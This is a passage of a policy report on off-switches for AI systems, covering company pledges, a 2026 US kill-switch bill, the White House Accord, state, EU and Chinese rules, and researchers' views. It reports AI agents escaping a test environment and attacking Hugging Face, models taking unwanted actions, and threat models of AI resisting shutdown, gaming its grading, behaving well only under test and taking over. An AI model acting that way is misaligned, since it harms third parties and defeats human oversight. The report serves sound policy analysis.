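Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop alone. The company also argued that tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards would require help from governments and the rest of the industry. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

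The argument from competition is reasonable, and Anthropic was not the first to allow for it. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI admits this publicly and stays more careful than the competitor. Google DeepMind has written that its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. But if every company may continue because another has, none of the promises binds when the race is close. That is when people would most need them, because a company with a comfortable lead gives up little by waiting. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the plain words of the Seoul commitments.

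Nine months later Amodei seemed to restore the pledge, at least in words. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Taken literally, this promise is stronger than the February policy because it makes no exception for competitors. But it sets no threshold, and nobody outside the company can check how confident Amodei is.

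NPR's report raises the question of who could hold him to it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model, founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trust. Anthropic's 5,300 employees own shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, although the founders and early staff will have far more than most. People with that much to lose may still choose safety, but their stake makes that choice harder.

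### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes the signatories as a rare coalition.

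The signatories are an odd mixture. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists safety researchers, accelerationists (who want AI built as fast as possible), the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, a month after Anthropic had named his company as a possible evaluator. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

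The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledge is true, and by Amodei's own account the company is close to the front of a race he considers dangerous. But the word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February change and explained it. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They object that Anthropic alone presents itself as the safe choice, so their statement gives no reason to think that OpenAI or xAI would be safer. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, and one of xAI's co-founders signed.

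Amodei's promise at the stock exchange came a day later, but it addressed worries about commercial pressure rather than replying directly to the statement. In his essay of 30 November, which comes closer to an answer, he denies that a race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He concedes that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes, but maintains that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. A few weeks before that essay, Mowshowitz (2026) had argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* for believing both sides, because a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

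### How outsiders grade the companies

The AI Safety Index found roughly the same. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes this scorecard. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. Eight independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

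The index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. It did not grade Microsoft. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which is the area closest to an off-switch and was the weakest even for the top-graded companies.

The grades are a year old, and much has changed since, including Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's monitoring. The institute is also not neutral. It campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement, though the experts do the grading. A larger limitation is that the index mostly measures what companies have written down and disclosed. Nobody tested how quickly a company could stop a model. OpenAI received one of the two best grades, and seven months later its agents attacked Hugging Face.

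### Has any company actually stopped a system?

Companies have stopped or held back AI systems many times, usually for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

| When | Company | What it stopped or held back | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft | The chatbot Tay, within a day of its launch | Users had led it to post racist messages. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | The full version of GPT-2, for nine months | OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce false text. |
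| November 2022 | Meta | The public demonstration of Galactica, after three days | It wrote convincing but false scientific text. |
| June 2023 | Meta | Voicebox, a speech generator | Meta feared misuse. |
| February 2024 | Google | Gemini's ability to create pictures of people | The pictures were historically inaccurate. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | An update to GPT-4o | It had made the model flatter users. |
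| July 2025 | xAI | Grok's written replies on X, for a short time | It had praised Hitler. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model was very good at finding flaws in software. |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | It took actions nobody wanted. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, permanently | It had escaped its test environment. |
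| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | OpenAI wanted to secure its research systems first. |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next models, for at least six weeks | It wanted more time for safety work. |

The earlier cases show that a company can withdraw a product quickly when it runs the model on its own servers and leaving the product up would mean a public scandal. They are little evidence of whether a company could stop a system that worked against the people stopping it, because neither Tay nor Grok tried to avoid being shut down.

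OpenAI's long-task model is a more relevant example. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and that it failed in ways the tests before its release to staff had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. Then it restored limited access. This is how the process should work, with people noticing a fault early and using the pause to fix it. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its staff worked out that other OpenAI models had probably broken into Hugging Face.

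The August stop went further because it affected models that OpenAI meant to sell. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Few companies have delayed valuable training because of how their own models behaved, and OpenAI lost time against competitors who had not yet slowed down. But OpenAI acted after an attack had become public. Ten days after describing the hold, it began training a significantly more powerful model, in what may or may not have been the postponed run.

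Some of these stops were permanent and others temporary, but it was always up to the company whether to start again. None of the companies has published the result of a drill in which it tried to halt every copy of a frontier model at once.

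## What do governments require or propose?

No U.S. federal law requires an AI developer to be able to shut down its models. Two bills in Congress would require this, but neither has passed. President Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which six companies signed in September 2026. California, the European Union and China have binding rules, but most cover disclosure, particular uses of AI, or services already open to the public. They offer little protection against a model in a developer's own test environment, where the July attack began.

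### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days earlier, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the two events. The incident drew attention to the bill, but the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the incident does not explain the bill's origin.

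The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules for the companies covered by the bill within 90 days of it becoming law. Each company would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill covers only companies that offer others access to an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The manufacturer with the invoice agent would have no new duties, because it only uses somebody else's model. A developer that published open weights but sold no access to them would probably not be covered either.

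The department could also order a shutdown itself. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself requires the department to determine first that an incident has occurred, so an alarming test result would not be enough. But the incident need not be catastrophic. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage counts, and so does a model that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that nobody intended. If the invoice agent began approving doubtful bills to clear them faster, that might qualify. The main restraint is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

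A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Officials would check compliance through an audit or inspection.

Lieu proposes fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the larger fine would ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay it. The more serious threat to such a company is that the department could ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

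The emergency power would rarely work quickly, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The agents in July took over Hugging Face's machines in less than a day. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a dangerous system and refused to stop it. Because the bill excludes structured testing, it might not have covered the July attack. Congress could change this by including any test in which a model reaches a system outside the test environment.

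Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the technical objection that capable models might resist shutdown. A law can't make a faulty switch work, but it can give companies a reason to find the fault before an emergency. The bill gives them a weak reason, because it provides for an audit after an emergency order and does not require regular drills.

OpenAI did not immediately comment on the bill, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. In the same article, Moran said that AI should keep advancing and that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

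Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they won, as Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the bill would need many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind.

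### One senator's objection

In mid-September senators had at least three AI bills to consider, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require an off-switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of the bills to advance. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that almost no time was left to act before the midterm elections.

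On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. This procedure saves weeks of debate, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Senate did not vote on whether advanced AI should have an off-switch, although headlines said it had "blocked" the bill.

Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Instead, he offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further.

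A law can meet most of Paul's objection by setting thresholds. Under the thresholds in Lieu's bill, almost no company that makes software for doctors would have to build anything. But many of these products run on frontier models. If a developer shut down the model behind the prescription software, the software would stop too, and doctors would need a backup. Lieu's bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It lists switching to a backup system among the milder measures the department might require, but it doesn't oblige hospitals to have one.

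Kennedy and Lieu disagree about who should decide whether to use the off-switch. Kennedy would require one in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to the company. That would not have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym agents and chose not to. Lieu would let the government overrule the company, but officials could then use a vague definition of an incident to punish a developer they dislike. That risk is plausible, since Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". Requiring a judge to review any emergency order within a day or two would reduce the risk of abuse without leaving the decision to the company alone.

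### The White House Accord

The Trump administration had relied on voluntary arrangements since the summer. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a framework under which the government can review frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so the public could not learn which models it covered.

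The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is public. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI in place of Altman. Despite its title, the accord isn't specifically about AI far more capable than people, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence".

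The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail. None of them requires an off-switch:

- *Internal controls.* Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. This covers models in training, which most laws leave out. But the accord does not require the company to be able to stop a model that gets round the controls.
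- *An internal team.* The company empowers a team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. A fix might include a shutdown, but the accord gives the team no explicit authority to order one.
- *An outside auditor.* An independent body assesses whether the controls work. It could test an off-switch only if the company had one and let the auditor examine it.
- *A board committee.* Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with what they reveal. Directors could already tell managers to stop a model.

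The internal team might have made the most difference in July. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in May. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the attacks. A team with real power could have pressed the point, but the word "empower" means little unless the company specifies what the team can do when executives disagree with it.

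The accord has no legal penalty, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard objected that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. But Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

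The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The text supports Amodei slightly better, because it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord is most useful as a public standard. If one of the six companies has another escape and turns out to have had no working internal team, its customers and the courts can point to a document its leader signed.

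### Trump from September to November

Trump's tone changed considerably over the autumn, but policy changed much less. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for pacing, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation.

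On 29 September, hours before the accord was signed, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He then told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

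In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That was a change from calling the danger a hoax. But on 19 November Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements are consistent if by guardrails he means measures that companies adopt themselves. On that reading, he might accept a law codifying the accord's four layers, since the accord itself allows for such a law. He would be less likely to sign Lieu's bill, which lets officials shut down a company's product. Kennedy's bill falls in between, because it imposes a duty but leaves the decision to the company.

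### California and New York

Two years earlier, in August 2024, California came close to requiring an off-switch when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer. A court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a violation that caused serious harm, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

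The shutdown clause worried people who publish open weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. Wiener limited the clause to copies the developer controls, which addressed that objection but meant that a shutdown would not cover downloaded copies.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a small model in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one that writes emails. His objection is sound for ordinary applications but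 weaker for loss of control, because the models most able to evade people have so far been the largest and most expensive.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, drops the shutdown clause. It took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send summaries to the state describing the risks of using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

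Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already met federal or European standards, and Andreessen Horowitz argued against state rules of this kind. The law's main strength is that California can fine a company for breaking promises in its own framework, such as a promise to halt a dangerous model. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

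New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul got that ban removed in negotiations and signed a version close to SB 53. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require an off-switch.

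OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final New York law while asking for a federal one. But Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI leader Brockman and OpenAI investor Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the law, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing stricter laws.

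### Europe's stop button

The European Union is the only one of these governments to have written a stop button into a general AI law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run a water supply. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state.

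The last requirement would prevent the double payments that can happen when someone stops an agent mid-task. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the act, though an agent that screened the manufacturer's job applicants would be. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The act also requires suppliers to help those people stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

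Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. They argued that the rules were unclear and that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. They were right about the standards, but the delay means that people affected by these systems will wait longer for the protection.

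Separate rules for the models themselves already apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it up to 3% of turnover if it refuses. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the largest daily fine in Lieu's bill.

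OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that explains how to comply with these rules. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the act. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is the nearest thing to a government-held off-switch in force in Europe, but using it would not stop the developer from running the model outside Europe. The act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

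### China and Britain

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to stop certain activities, mostly those involving illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must stop producing and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to comply, and can have foreign services blocked in China. The rules cover services for the Chinese public and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they would not have applied to a test like OpenAI's.

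China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for keeping AI under human control at all times, and a government-backed safety framework of September 2025 treats loss of control as a risk that developers should prevent. The goal of constant human control does not specify how humans would stop a system or which humans should have control, and a company, its customers and the state could each claim that role. Chinese companies have less room to resist an order than American ones, so Beijing could probably stop a domestic developer quickly once it knew of a problem. It is harder to judge from outside whether the developer would report the problem promptly.

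The British government rejected a compulsory off-switch in September 2026. The governing Labour Party had promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Britain has instead concentrated on testing. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models, often before release, with their developers' cooperation. This gives the government some of the best information any state has about what the models can do, but the institute cannot order a company to stop a model.

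### Agreements between countries

The United States and China have agreed on human control in principle but published little about what it would involve. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as Rugaber and colleagues report. Within a week, Trump played down the agreement, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

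Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. So far the incident channel is the more practical result, because officials could use it in an emergency without first agreeing on what human control means.

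Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. It also includes no penalties and does not require signatories to be able to stop a system. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so outside scrutiny alone does not explain their absence.

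Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal on 23 November. Guterres cannot compel any government to take part. A year is very short for a treaty, but it would be enough to agree on something smaller, such as which incidents countries must report to each other and whom they should call.

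### How the measures compare with what executives ask for

| Measure | What someone must be able to stop | Who decides | Status and largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A frontier model on offer to customers, or one user's access | The developer, or Homeland Security after an incident | Bill in the House; $20 million a day |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An advanced model sold in the United States | The developer | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
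| White House Accord | Nothing specified | The company | Signed; no penalty |
| California, SB 1047 | A training run and all copies the developer controls | The developer | Vetoed in 2024; 30% of the cost of training computing |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing specified | The developer, under its own framework | In force; $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing specified | The developer, under its own framework | Applies from January 2027; $3 million |
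| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system in use | The person overseeing it | Applies from December 2027; €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The sale of a model in the EU | The European Commission | In force; €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China's generative AI rules | Illegal output, a user's access or a service | The provider or the regulator | In force; suspension of the service |
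| Paris Call | Nothing specified | The signatories | Signed; no penalty |

Companies that deploy AI come closest to getting what they ask for. Article 14 gives the person controlling an AI system much the same power as Nadella's rule on containment would, and it covers some of the infrastructure for which Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" in 2023. Article 14 is stricter than Nadella's essay because it makes the stop function a legal duty.

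Jack Clark's suggestion of an off-switch that a third party can verify has made less progress. The outside auditors in the accord could test one, but nothing requires them to. Lieu's bill could come close to what Clark suggested with a small amendment requiring a yearly shutdown drill in front of an inspector. The drill would cost far less than most of what Amodei proposes.

Amodei's own principles go well beyond any measure in the table, since he would let the government or licensed testers block training inside a company. SB 1047 is the only measure here that expressly covered a training run, and it would have left the decision to stop to the developer. A company that opposed the bill in 2024 may sincerely have changed its mind as models have become much more capable. Its lobbying on the next bill will be better evidence of that than its signature on an accord without penalties.

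### Can one country stop a system run in another?

A common objection to all these laws is that they apply only within national borders, while people can use AI across them. Even if the United States could shut down its own models, people could still run Chinese ones, or download open weights and run them anywhere.

The objection is only partly right, because the developer's location matters most. An order to OpenAI in San Francisco would also apply to the servers it controls abroad, so an American law could stop an American model worldwide. Nearly all developers of the most capable models are American. If Amodei is right about their lead over China, an American law could cover the most dangerous systems for up to about a year before comparable ones appeared elsewhere. After that, it would still cover a large share of them. The July attack came from an American company's tests, and stopping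 it did not require a treaty.

Other countries are in a weaker position. Britain or France could ban an American model from sale, but that would not protect their hospitals from agents attacking over the internet from a data centre in Virginia. They would also have no say if Washington shut down a model those hospitals relied on. Lieu's bill would require the company to notify users as far as practicable, but it does not mention foreign governments.

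Models with open weights are harder to control, because a country can act only against the copies it finds on its own territory. Chip controls could help, but only after years of work by several countries.

When an AI system escapes in one country and attacks another, the quickest remedy is often for the attacked country to telephone the country where the system is running, whose government can order the operator to cut the system's network connection. The victim may be the first to notice the attack, as Hugging Face was the first to tell the public in July. A call requires much less of rival states than an agreement on pacing.

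Even so, the call would require some trust. If agents in a Chinese data centre attacked an American bank, American officials might suspect deliberate hacking, and Chinese officials might deny everything. To prove where the attack came from, the Americans might have to reveal how they monitor Chinese networks. The incident channel will help only if both governments decide in advance what evidence they will share and how quickly a country must act on a warning.

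## How do researchers' views compare with those of executives?

Researchers disagree even more widely than executives do. Some expect superintelligence to kill everybody, while others think the fear of escape is left over from science fiction. Officials warned about an escaping AI system will probably ask scientists how dangerous it is, and the answer will depend on which scientists they ask.

### Hinton: a machine could talk people out of it

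In September 2026, the week Kennedy's bill reached the Senate floor, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). ZN.UA's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює* (2026) reports his argument that superintelligent systems could convince people not to use the switch. Hinton had made a similar prediction three years earlier, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*.

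Nadella's controls stop a model from tampering with its off-switch, but they do not answer this objection, because the person at the switch still needs advice and the system may be the best-informed adviser available. The system might not have to lie to discourage a shutdown. For example, one that schedules a hospital's operations could truthfully list the patients a shutdown would harm.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, began a series of games in which he played an imprisoned AI and tried to persuade a volunteer, through typed messages, to release him. The volunteers were determined not to, but he succeeded in three of five games. He never published the transcripts, and five games are weak evidence, but a superintelligence would presumably argue better than he did.

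The best reply to Hinton's objection is to decide in advance when a system will be stopped. OpenAI's staff are now supposed to pause a suspicious run unless they can show that the alarm is false, and a chip that needs a licence stops working if nobody renews it. With either arrangement, nobody has to win an argument during an emergency. A system could still spend years persuading people to change the rules. But Hinton's objection is about the long run, and the bills in Congress would cover the models of the next few years, which an off-switch could stop even if it would fail against a superintelligence.

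Hinton would rather make AI care about people. He said at a conference in August that people need to find a way to give AI systems goodwill towards humans, so that they "care about us more than they care about themselves" (CNN, 2026). If this worked, people would not need to overpower an AI to switch it off. But nobody knows how to train a model to care. It is also unclear how to confirm that a model does care, because it may behave kindly only when it detects a test.

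He gave the *Atlantic* the example of people telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, he said, while a very intelligent one would realise that people wanted cleaner air for their own sake. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton expects even a benevolent superintelligence to take control much of the time, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

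Hinton's policy views are closer to Amodei's than his fears suggest. He supports placing outside experts inside AI companies because the public currently depends on whistleblowers. He thinks a slowdown agreed among companies is better than nothing but not enough, and he compares good regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. In July 2025, he told the One Decision podcast that he saw no chance of stopping AI's development.

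"All of his predictions have been wrong," Jensen Huang said of Hinton in a September interview with Ezra Klein, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Hinton has made bad predictions, including one in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He said hospitals should stop training them, but hospitals still employ them. However, a few years without a catastrophe would not refute his estimate of a 10 to 20% risk of extinction. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. In the interview with Klein, Huang also said that AI labs should not ship systems they do not control. That rule is demanding, but it would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI had not shipped the research model behind most of it.

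### Christiano: the brakes need time to build

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. In Toronto in November, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover, the permanent and extreme kind of loss of control, he means that AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one citizen trying to stop the US military.

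*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano's "coin flip" estimate for an all-out race covers those three years. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, or significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the above-10% and one-in-three estimates together imply that he sees a more than 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year.

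Christiano's argument starts with training, in which developers reward models for high scores and the models learn to game the grading instead of helping people, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. If AI then speeds up AI research, models could go from having moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months. Developers might see warning signs during those months and want to stop, but Christiano doubts they could, because a rival that had stolen their models or methods could carry on.

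He would therefore slow down before the signs appear. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in Toronto (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Slowing down would mean "not training GPT-7". He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to 12. By this report's definitions, he is asking for a pause, whereas Amodei is asking for pacing.

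Amodei estimates that a pause of that length could use up the whole American lead. Christiano replies that a lead based on secrets is worth little if others can steal them. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their algorithmic work. If so, a company that keeps improving its algorithms is partly doing research for its rivals. This is a better argument for an immediate pause than the size of the risk alone, because even someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely might accept it for national security reasons.

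Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that the board member spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. When he joined the board in September, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. He wants a halt, which OpenAI's chief executive has not ordered.

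Christiano also says an off-switch might fail because an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and play rival groups against each other. Ordinary people might not know whether an AI was escaping or a government was abusing its power. A drill in a data centre would not test for these problems.

### Bengio and Russell: build something safer

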